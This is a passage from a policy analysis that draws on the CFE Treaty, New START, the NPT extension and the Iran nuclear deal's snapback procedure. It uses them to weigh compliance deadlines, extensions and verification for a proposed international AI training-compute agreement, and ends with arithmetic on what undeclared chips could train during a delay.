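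The CFE Treaty allowed withdrawal but had no clause on suspension. The United States, Britain, Turkey and others disputed Russia's right to suspend it, while Russia argued that the right to withdraw included the lesser right to suspend. In November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped giving Russia data and admitting its inspectors, but kept to the treaty's numerical limits.

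The suspension came 11 years after the flank agreement and arose mainly from other disputes, so it is weak evidence that the 1996 concession destroyed the treaty. During those years the other parties kept inspecting Russian forces and receiving data on them. They might have lost this access much sooner if they had refused any change, although nobody can know whether Russia would have left. The critics were right about the flank limits themselves, since Russia exceeded them again and won another increase.

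Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). The United States suspended its obligations from 7 December. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023) justified this by a fundamental change of circumstances, citing Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine. Russia had used a similar argument when it asked for relief from the flank limits in 1993, but its full-scale invasion of another member gave the United States a much stronger case.

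## New START: extending a treaty's life when its limits are already met

Russia twice exceeded its CFE flank limits and had them raised both times. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Russia and the United States both met the limits on time, so neither needed a later compliance deadline. They did have to renegotiate the date on which the treaty would end.

### Seven years to comply, ten years to live

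New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, took effect on 5 February 2011. Article II gave each side seven years, until 5 February 2018, to come within three limits:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers.
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, counting each bomber as one warhead.
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

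Under Article XIV, the treaty would last ten years, until 5 February 2021, and the parties could extend it by up to five. Inspections began in 2011, but the limits applied for only the last three of the original ten years. The extension to 2026 meant they applied for eight. An AI agreement with Finke's proposed five-year term would need a compliance period much shorter than New START's seven years.

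The extension of New START kept both parties under their obligations for longer, whereas a state that is behind schedule asks for more time in order to delay its obligations. If the talks had failed in 2021, the treaty would have expired with neither side in breach, and both could have deployed as many weapons as they liked.

The 1991 START treaty, New START's predecessor, required the parties to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension, and it allowed successive five-year extensions. New START's negotiators kept neither provision. Either party could raise the question of extension at any time, and the parties settled it two days before the treaty was due to expire.

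### The attempt to sell an extension

Both governments first tried to use the expiry date as leverage for other demands. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) reports that in March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington said Russia would not discuss an extension until the United States dealt with Russian complaints about how it had converted submarine launch tubes and bombers. Russia dropped this condition by the end of the year.

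The Trump administration wanted much more. It objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, several new Russian systems and the whole of China's arsenal. Some analysts advised extending the treaty first and negotiating about these weapons afterwards. Others thought Russia valued the limits on American forces so highly that it would make concessions to keep them, and the administration took this view. The offers developed as follows:

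| Offer | Length of extension | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, December 2019 | Not specified | None |
| United States, August 2020 | Not specified | A political agreement on a new treaty covering all warheads, with stronger verification and a way for China to join |
| United States, early October 2020 | Reportedly one to two years | A verified freeze on both nuclear arsenals for the same period |
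| Russia, 16 October 2020 | At least one year | None, with talks continuing |
| Russia, 20 October 2020 | One year | A freeze on both arsenals, with no further American conditions |
| United States, January 2021 | Five years | None |

In September 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, warned that the United States would demand more for an extension if Russia delayed. He also said the United States would quickly put warheads back on its missiles if the treaty lapsed. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, replied that Russia would not accept the American terms even for a five-year extension, "let alone for a shorter period".

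By late October both governments had accepted the idea of a one-year freeze, but they had not defined what they would freeze, and they disagreed about verification. The United States wanted to settle the verification rules before extending the treaty and suggested monitoring the perimeters of warhead factories. Russia wanted to leave verification until afterwards and considered the demand an unacceptable extra condition.

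The American threat to let the treaty lapse was weak, because a lapse would have freed Russia from the treaty's limits too. Russia also had a good reason to wait, because Joe Biden, the challenger in the upcoming US election, supported an extension. An expiry date gives a party bargaining power only if the other side fears the lapse more and does not expect a better offer before it happens.

### Sixteen days in 2021

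Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. The next day, his administration announced that it would seek the full five-year extension. The two governments exchanged diplomatic notes on 26 January, and the Russian parliament approved the necessary law on 27 January. President Vladimir Putin signed it on 29 January, and a second exchange of notes completed the extension on 3 February.

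Biden could extend New START without asking the Senate, because it had accepted the extension clause when it approved the treaty in 2010. He therefore avoided the kind of bargaining that had led to 14 Senate conditions on the CFE flank agreement.

Officials from the outgoing administration had urged Biden to hold Russia to the freeze it had discussed in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, other specialists replied that there was no agreement to hold Russia to, because the parties had never settled what to limit or how to count it. Biden did give up a chance to bargain, but a one-year extension would have expired on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and might have used up the only extension the treaty allowed. The limits would then very probably have ended four years earlier than they did.

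The Biden administration had hoped to use the five-year extension to negotiate limits on all of Russia's nuclear weapons. The two governments held three rounds of talks between July 2021 and January 2022, but the United States broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine. The governments never began formal negotiations on a successor treaty, although the extension had given them enough time to negotiate one.

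### Limits without inspectors

New START let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At missile bases, inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, which satellites cannot detect. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

The parties therefore extended the treaty while no inspections were taking place. Secretary of State Antony Blinken still listed on-site inspections among the benefits of the extension. The notes changed the expiry date but did not set a date for inspectors to return. Setting one probably seemed unnecessary in early 2021, when both governments expected the pandemic to end and neither was refusing inspections for political reasons.

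Russia refused inspections in August 2022, complaining that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, arguing that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while they and their allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending the required data, and the United States later withheld its own. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits.

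Article XIV allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but the treaty had no clause on suspension. The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid, as it had when Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. Suspending participation suited Russia better than withdrawing, because it ended the inspections while the United States stayed within the limits.

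For the last three years, each government had to judge the other's compliance from satellites and other intelligence. If the parties to an AI treaty lost their inspectors, they could still see large data centres from space and estimate their electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips inside were serving existing models or training a new one above the limit.

The 2021 notes could have made the extension depend on inspections resuming by a certain date. Russia would then have had to admit inspectors or openly break the condition. If it had refused, the United States would have had to choose between limits it could not inspect and no limits, the same choice it faced in 2023, when it kept the limits. Such a condition would help more if a missed date triggered a smaller response than ending the extension, such as extra data exchanges.

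### The expiry and the months since

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe the treaty's main limits for a year after it ended, as a political promise without inspections. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The parties had already used the five-year extension that Article XIV allowed, so keeping the treaty legally in force would have required an amendment ratified by both countries. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

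Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that an extension would not have benefited the United States "even if we could have legally extended the treaty". In his remarks, quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), he argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. The Los Angeles Times put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. Trump called New START a "bad deal" and wanted a new treaty that included China.

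In 2021 American officials argued that limits on Russia were especially useful when relations were bad. Relations were even worse in 2026, but a different administration gave more weight to China, and Russia no longer admitted inspectors. The United States could let the treaty expire without having to prove a fundamental change of circumstances or give notice of withdrawal. Under a fixed-term AI agreement, a government worried about a fast-growing rival outside the agreement could do the same.

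American and Russian negotiators discussed the problem in Abu Dhabi as the treaty expired. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said afterwards that both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. Axios had reported a possible informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months, but Peskov said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". The two militaries did agree to reopen a high-level channel closed since 2021.

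The talks on limits did not follow. In late September Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

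China has traditionally refused to join arms-control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat this position in his published remarks, which was the most encouraging sign. But Trump said the same day that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up, so China may not have dropped its old demand.

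Washington and Moscow had an earlier gap between treaties, when START expired in December 2009 and New START took effect 14 months later. But they were already close to finishing New START when START expired, and they signed it four months later. Ten months after New START expired, they do not appear to have begun negotiating a replacement.

### The treaty that gave up its expiry date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also began with a fixed term. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons, requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and bans nuclear weapons for every other member. The treaty took effect in 1970, and its members had to meet after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could decide for everyone, without new ratifications.

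The non-nuclear states had a rare chance to bargain in 1995, because the nuclear powers badly wanted the treaty to become permanent. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries proposed renewable periods of 25 years instead. More than 100 of the 178 members supported an indefinite extension, enough to win a vote, but a narrow or bitter victory would have weakened the treaty. The conference therefore adopted the extension without a vote on 11 May 1995, together with several promises:

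- Governments would complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and promptly negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons.
- The nuclear powers would pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
- Members would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in the years before it.
- Members would work towards a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored this resolution, which Arab states had sought because Israel was outside the treaty.

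The extension was legally binding and unconditional, so it would stand even if the nuclear powers broke these promises. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and France began a new series of tests in September. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on nuclear material have not begun, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals substantially, though mainly through bilateral agreements that served their own interests.

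The non-nuclear states can still criticise the nuclear powers at review conferences and refuse to endorse a final document. But these conferences work by consensus, so any nuclear power can also block a document, and the treaty continues either way. A non-nuclear state could threaten to withdraw, but that might encourage its neighbours to seek nuclear weapons. In 2017, many governments instead negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, though Finke points out that no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

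The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, which showed how little the members could now demand. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

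The draft had already lost much of its content. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that it no longer included a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. In 1995 the non-nuclear states could have made such talks a condition of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2026 they had no comparable leverage. Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association blaming "inaction, inattention, and intransigence" by the major powers.

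But the NPT is still in force, unlike New START. If its members had extended it for 25 years in 1995 instead of indefinitely, it would have expired in 2020, when the United States and Russia could not even agree on a one-year freeze. Keeping an expiry date might have produced more disarmament, but it would also have put the ban on new nuclear states at risk. Losing the ban would have hurt the non-nuclear states too, which limited how hard they could bargain.

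Under Indonesia's proposal, each 25-year period would have led to another unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. As a compromise, an AI treaty could use the same default with much shorter periods, perhaps of three years. States that had accepted limits while others kept more advanced models could demand progress at the end of each period, and the limits would stay in place if the parties failed to agree. The United States and China would probably refuse to let a majority end the treaty, but they could reserve that decision for themselves, just as the MIRI draft reserves for them the decision to loosen its limits.

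## Iran's nuclear programme: expiry dates, repeated extensions and automatic sanctions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which Iran belongs, no longer has an expiry date, but it does not limit how much uranium a member may enrich for peaceful purposes. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations generally need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90 per cent, and the same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both. Six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) therefore negotiated separate limits with Iran, in an interim agreement in 2013 and a longer deal in 2015.

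The parties extended the interim agreement six times. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the date on which they would lose the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but Iran did not meet their conditions.

### A political deal with binding sanctions

The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was not a treaty, and nobody signed it. The US State Department told a congressman that it consisted of "political commitments" and that its success would depend on verification and the threat of renewed sanctions (Weybrecht, 2015, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*). President Barack Obama could carry it out without new legislation because Congress had already given presidents the power to waive sanctions. Weybrecht pointed out that the next president could lawfully use the same discretion to reimpose them, and Donald Trump did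 so in 2018.

The UN Security Council gave part of the arrangement legal force in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), endorses the deal and "urges its full implementation", wording that arguably does not make Iran's promises about uranium binding. The provisions on sanctions do bind every member state, because they are decisions under Article 41 of the UN Charter. They ended the earlier UN sanctions once inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps, set a ten-year limit on the resolution, and laid down how the sanctions could return.

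### The interim agreement and its extensions

The interim agreement took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, to keep Iran's programme from advancing while the parties negotiated. Iran then had 209.1 kg of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent. About 250 kg would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Extension of the Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). Iran agreed to stop making this material, dilute half of its stock and convert the rest into oxide powder, which is harder to enrich. It also agreed not to expand its enrichment plants or finish its reactor at Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the enrichment plants every day.

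In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and released part of Iran's frozen oil revenue. The parties then extended the arrangement on these terms:

| Period | Steps by Iran | Money released | What inspectors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six months, to 20 July 2014 | Dilute or convert 209.1 kg of 20 per cent gas; add no centrifuges | $4.2 billion | Iran had dealt with all the gas |
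| Four months, to 24 November 2014 | Turn 25 kg of 20 per cent powder into reactor fuel; turn about 3 tons of uranium enriched to under 2 per cent into natural uranium | $2.8 billion | Iran had done both |
| Seven months, to 30 June 2015 | Turn another 35 kg of powder into fuel; limit work on advanced centrifuges | $700 million a month | Iran's stock of low-enriched gas was under its ceiling |
| Seven, three and three days, to 13 July 2015 | Continue the freeze | Terms of relief unchanged | Monitoring continued |
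| From 14 July 2015 to the start of the new deal's sanctions relief | Continue the freeze and prepare for the new limits | Terms of relief unchanged | Iran had taken the new deal's first steps by January 2016 |

During the first two extensions, Iran received money at the original rate of $700 million a month, so prolonging the talks did not increase its monthly income. Meanwhile, it continued to lose much more to sanctions. The State Department estimated that oil sanctions would cost Iran $15 billion during the first extension alone, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014). Iran therefore had a strong financial reason to finish the talks.

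In the first six months, Iran also received some payments only after the IAEA had confirmed that dilution was on schedule. The IAEA (2014) reported that Iran had diluted 104.56 kg by 14 April 2014, and World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014) reported that it had diluted or converted the whole stock by July. The Arms Control Association noted reports that Iranian banks had trouble receiving part of the money, even after the six powers had released it.

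The parties also used the second extension to clarify an ambiguous rule that allowed Iran to continue its existing research practices. In November 2014, the IAEA reported that Iran had intermittently fed uranium gas into an IR-5, a newer type of centrifuge. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, said this might be a violation. The Arms Control Association disagreed, because the text was unclear and Iran had not accumulated any enriched uranium from the test. The new terms banned gas in the IR-5 and further stages of testing for three other models. They also doubled the number of inspections at centrifuge workshops and allowed them at very short notice.

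The extra monitoring was cheap. The IAEA expected it to cost about €5.5 million through the end of June 2015 and asked its members for €4.6 million of that, according to Report.az's *IAEA Director General asks member states to allocate 4.6 million euros*.

A second dispute arose as the long extension ended. Iran's stock of gas enriched to 5 per cent was 7,537 kg, under a ceiling of roughly 7,650 kg, according to The Japan Times' *IAEA says Iran reduced uranium stockpile* (2015). Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and Stricker (2015), in *Iran's Newly Produced Low Enriched Uranium Hexafluoride*, objected that Iran should have converted all its newly enriched gas into uranium dioxide but had converted only 9 per cent. According to The Iran Primer, an American official replied that technical problems had prevented full conversion to dioxide, but that Iran had turned the excess into another form of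 oxide and stayed under the ceiling.

The critics had a fair point about the wording, because the conversion line was supposed to produce dioxide. But the ceiling mattered more to the risk of a bomb, and inspectors had checked it. The IAEA's figure is better evidence than the official's assurance, because the American government hoped to conclude the talks within days and so had an interest in declaring Iran compliant.

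Iran received these extensions even though it was not meeting all its obligations. The State Department's compliance report of June 2015 found that Iran had fulfilled its interim commitments but was still violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection agreement with the IAEA, according to Iran Watch's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* (2015). The six powers evidently did not need to trust Iran in general, as long as they could measure what it was doing with its uranium.

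The last short extensions each gave the negotiators in Vienna a few more days and added no new steps. The parties agreed to them "by mutual consent", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance on the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015). After the deal on 14 July, the American sanctions office, OFAC (2015), continued the interim relief until Implementation Day, when inspectors would confirm Iran's first steps under the new deal. That day came on 16 January 2016.

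### The deal's expiry dates

The 2015 deal limited Iran more tightly than the interim agreement had, and for much longer, but most limits had an end date. The parties counted the UN dates from 18 October 2015, when they formally adopted the deal, and most of the nuclear ones from January 2016:

| Date | What would end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on conventional arms sales |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
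| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The main cap on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2031 | The 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment and the 300 kg cap on Iran's uranium stock |
| January 2036 | Special monitoring of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Special monitoring of uranium concentrate |
| No date | Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons, and its ordinary inspection duties |

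Critics, including the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said these dates rewarded waiting because Iran could obey the limits for 10 or 15 years, use the sanctions relief to strengthen its economy, and then build an enrichment industry large enough to produce bomb material in weeks. Obama partly conceded this in an April 2015 interview, saying that after about 13 years the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero.

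The deal's defenders replied that longer terms were unobtainable and that without a deal there would be no caps at all. Western negotiators had reportedly wanted about 20 years and Iran about five. The defenders also stressed that inspections would outlast the caps. Iran had agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places a government has not declared, and to seek its ratification by 2023. They argued that a future American president would therefore know more about Iran's programme than Obama had, and could still reimpose sanctions or use force.

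Inspectors can report that a country has begun making bomb material but cannot stop it, so if production takes only weeks, other governments have very little time to respond. The critics were right about that weakness, but they rarely explained how the United States could have persuaded Iran to accept permanent limits, or persuaded Russia and China to keep sanctions in place until Iran did.

In January 2018, Trump said he would leave the deal unless the Europeans helped to remove its expiry dates. The Europeans could not rewrite a deal that also included Iran, Russia and China, but they discussed a separate understanding about new sanctions. These talks made progress on missiles and inspections but stalled on the expiry dates. Trump left in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the caps in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and began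 enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April.

The deal collapsed long before the caps were due to end, so nobody can know whether Iran would have waited until 2031 and then expanded its programme. The defenders' argument about inspections also failed, because Iran had accepted the Additional Protocol only as part of the deal. An AI agreement with temporary limits and permanent inspections would have the same weakness if a government could treat a rival's withdrawal as a reason to stop admitting inspectors.

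When the UN missile restrictions on Iran ended in October 2023, Britain, France, Germany and the EU kept their own sanctions, which they had promised to lift on the same day, because Iran was breaking the deal. Iran later cited this decision in its case against snapback.

### How snapback worked

Paragraphs 11 to 13 of Resolution 2231 set out the procedure:

1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. It did not need a finding by the IAEA or a court.
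2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. During the 30 days, the parties were to try to settle the issue. The notifying state could stop the process by telling the Council that they had.
4. If the Council did not adopt the draft, six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

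A permanent member of the Council can normally veto new sanctions. But Russia and China could not use a veto to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning, because the Council had approved their return in 2015 and the only remaining vote was on a resolution to keep them lifted. A veto by any permanent member would have brought the sanctions back, so France, Britain or the United States could use one for that purpose.

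Russia and China had accepted this procedure in advance, presumably because it applied only to Iran and lasted ten years. An AI agreement could use the same procedure if a state missed its deadline, for example to restore export controls on chips. But the United States and China would each have to let the other trigger a penalty simply because it believed there had been a violation.

The resolution also limited the damage to companies, since the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to permitted contracts signed before then.

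### The offer to postpone it

The procedure took 30 days and Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, so any government that wanted to use the procedure had to give notice by mid-September. Russia would chair the Council in October, which gave the Europeans another reason to finish before then.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, theoretically enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the uranium's location or condition.

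In July, Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the October deadline, reportedly by up to six months. They wanted Iran to let inspectors return to its nuclear sites, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States. Iran answered that the three countries had no right to use snapback and so had nothing to postpone. It also had good reason to doubt the value of talks with the United States, which had just bombed it.

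The Europeans could not have granted the postponement by themselves. The deadline was part of a binding resolution, so the Council would have had to adopt a new resolution, with at least nine votes and no veto. If the Europeans had waited for Iran to comply, their power to restore the sanctions would have expired on 18 October, whatever Iran had done with its uranium.

On 28 August they notified the Council. They kept the offer open for the next 30 days. On 9 September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but without a timetable for the bombed sites, and the Europeans did not consider this enough. The Council then voted twice:

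| Date | Draft resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported both drafts. Russia and China had written the second, which offered the same six months the Europeans had offered but required nothing specific from Iran. Neither draft came close to nine votes, so no veto was needed.

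The terms of a delay were still in dispute at the end. President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran said that the United States had asked for all of Iran's enriched uranium in return for a three-month delay, and would then have made new demands. If his account is accurate, the Americans asked for much more than the Europeans had, and offered less. For each extension in 2014, Iran had given up a few dozen kilograms of uranium powder and received hundreds of millions of dollars a month.

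The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on missile work. The old resolutions also require Iran to suspend enrichment completely, which the 2015 deal did not.

### Two views of the law

Iran, Russia and China argued on three main grounds that the notification had no legal effect. They said the Europeans had broken their own commitments, especially by keeping sanctions in 2023, and that a party that fails to perform a bargain cannot claim its benefits. They also said the Europeans had not properly completed the deal's internal dispute procedure before going to the Council, and that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018.

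The Europeans replied that they had never left the deal. They had started its dispute procedure in January 2020 and spent years trying to restore compliance, while Iran's uranium stock grew to more than 40 times the agreed limit. In their view, they had kept sanctions in 2023 because of Iran's breaches, so Iran could not use those sanctions to excuse the breaches.

The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. Paragraph 11 requires only that a participant "believes" another is failing to perform, and paragraph 10 merely encourages the parties to use the deal's own procedures first. The unclean-hands argument has some basis in general international law. But Iran's breaches began four years before the Europeans kept their sanctions, and its enrichment to 60 per cent went far beyond a proportionate response.

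The Europeans had disputed an earlier attempt to use snapback, which the United States made in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant, and the Council took no action. The Europeans' position in 2025 was consistent with this, since they had stayed in the deal. But the 2020 attempt showed that snapback is automatic only when enough governments accept the trigger as valid.

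The two sides also disagree about what happened on 18 October 2025. Paragraph 8 would have ended Resolution 2231 and closed the Iranian nuclear issue at the Council on that day, but paragraph 9 cancels this if the sanctions have already returned. The Western governments therefore hold that the old resolutions have no end date. Russia and China consider the notification invalid, so in their view Resolution 2231 ended and the issue closed on schedule. *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, shows that they still held this position in July 2026.

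### Sanctions without inspectors

The automatic procedure restored the sanctions but could not make every government enforce them. In June 2026, France, Britain, the United States and five other countries urged all UN members to apply them in full, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Council's sanctions committee, which is supposed to oversee enforcement, normally works by consensus, so Russia and China can prevent it from acting.

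On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The next day Western governments pressed for the UN's Iran sanctions committee to resume work, which Russia and China opposed (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the referral as the first of its kind in 20 years. It is unlikely to lead to new measures, because Russia and China can veto them. Iran had already called the planned referral a sign that snapback had failed, according to Press TV's *Iran slams Western UN referral push as ‘desperate action’* (2026).

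Inspectors still have no access to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, but has not done so since June 2025. It also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began. The only site they have inspected since then is the power station at Bushehr.

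Later that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*, 2026). Iran blamed the attacks. Gulf News found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap to move towards a bomb, though nobody outside Iran could rule it out. The same report quoted an Iranian deputy minister as saying that inspectors would remain barred from the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

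Iran's objection is partly self-serving, but it raises a problem for an AI treaty too. A rival could also use a register of data centres to choose what to bomb, and the MIRI draft allows military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A government that expected an attack would have a reason to stop reporting just when its partners most wanted information.

The Russian and Chinese draft that the Europeans refused would have preserved their power to trigger snapback for another six months. It might also have saved the Cairo arrangement, which Iran abandoned after the sanctions returned. But Iran had not committed to a date for showing inspectors the 60 per cent uranium, and six more months without inspection could have given it time to hide the material or enrich it further. The Europeans would then have faced the same decision in April 2026 with even less information.

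Extending the talks in November 2014 was less risky for the six powers because inspectors were visiting Iran's enrichment plants every day. The negotiators knew that Iran had about 75 kg of powder enriched to 20 per cent left, and could ask it to turn 35 kg into fuel over the next seven months. If Iran had cheated at those plants, the powers would probably have found out quickly and could have stopped the monthly payments. The extension therefore continued a freeze that inspectors could verify. In September 2025, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for several bombs and inspectors could not account for it, so the Europeans would have had to grant the extension without knowing what they were freezing.

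## What more time would allow a state to do, and what inspectors could check

Before giving a state more time to comply with an AI limit, other governments would want to know as much about its chips as the six powers knew about Iran's uranium in 2014. They could use published specifications to calculate much of what the chips could do.

### The arithmetic of a delay

An Nvidia H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Real training runs achieve only part of that speed, partly because chips have to wait for data. At 40 per cent of the maximum, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, which is 80 years on one chip or about three days on 10,000 chips.

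A state that kept 10,000 H100-equivalents undeclared during a 120-day delay could use them to perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, or 41 times the limit. This total depends on the assumed number format and utilisation. If the chips used 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, they would reach the limit in just over a day and could perform about 100 times the limit in 120 days. Failed runs and breakdowns would reduce either total.

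Much smaller clusters could also exceed the draft's limits. In 120 days, about 240 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP, and about 24 could reach the lower limit on further training of existing models. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be registered, so nearly every cluster that a late state had not yet registered could break at least one limit during the delay.

A state that takes four more months to destroy a sealed stockpile of nerve agent keeps its weapons for longer but gains no new ones. By contrast, a state that leaves its AI chips running for four months can train a new model, which it would still have after registering the chips. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. He adds that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips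 to train but only a few to run.

The same delay is much less useful to a state whose missing chips are scattered. The country in the earlier example needs 90 more days to trace 300 small clusters. If each had 50 H100-equivalents, one cluster working alone could perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in that time, or 15 per cent of the main training limit. The country's partners should worry less about this than about one unregistered data centre with 10,000 chips, even though the clusters hold more chips in total.

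### The pace of AI progress

AI developers can make a lot of progress in four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines better hardware, greater investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would roughly double in 120 days.

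Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the United States stopped training on the agreed date and China continued at its usual pace for another 120 days, China could close more than half of that gap.

A fixed training limit also loosens as methods improve, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an improvement of two to six times a year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

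The next table applies three of these rates to a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long rivals who obeyed the limit would take to match a model trained with 41 times as much computation if they relied only on better algorithms.

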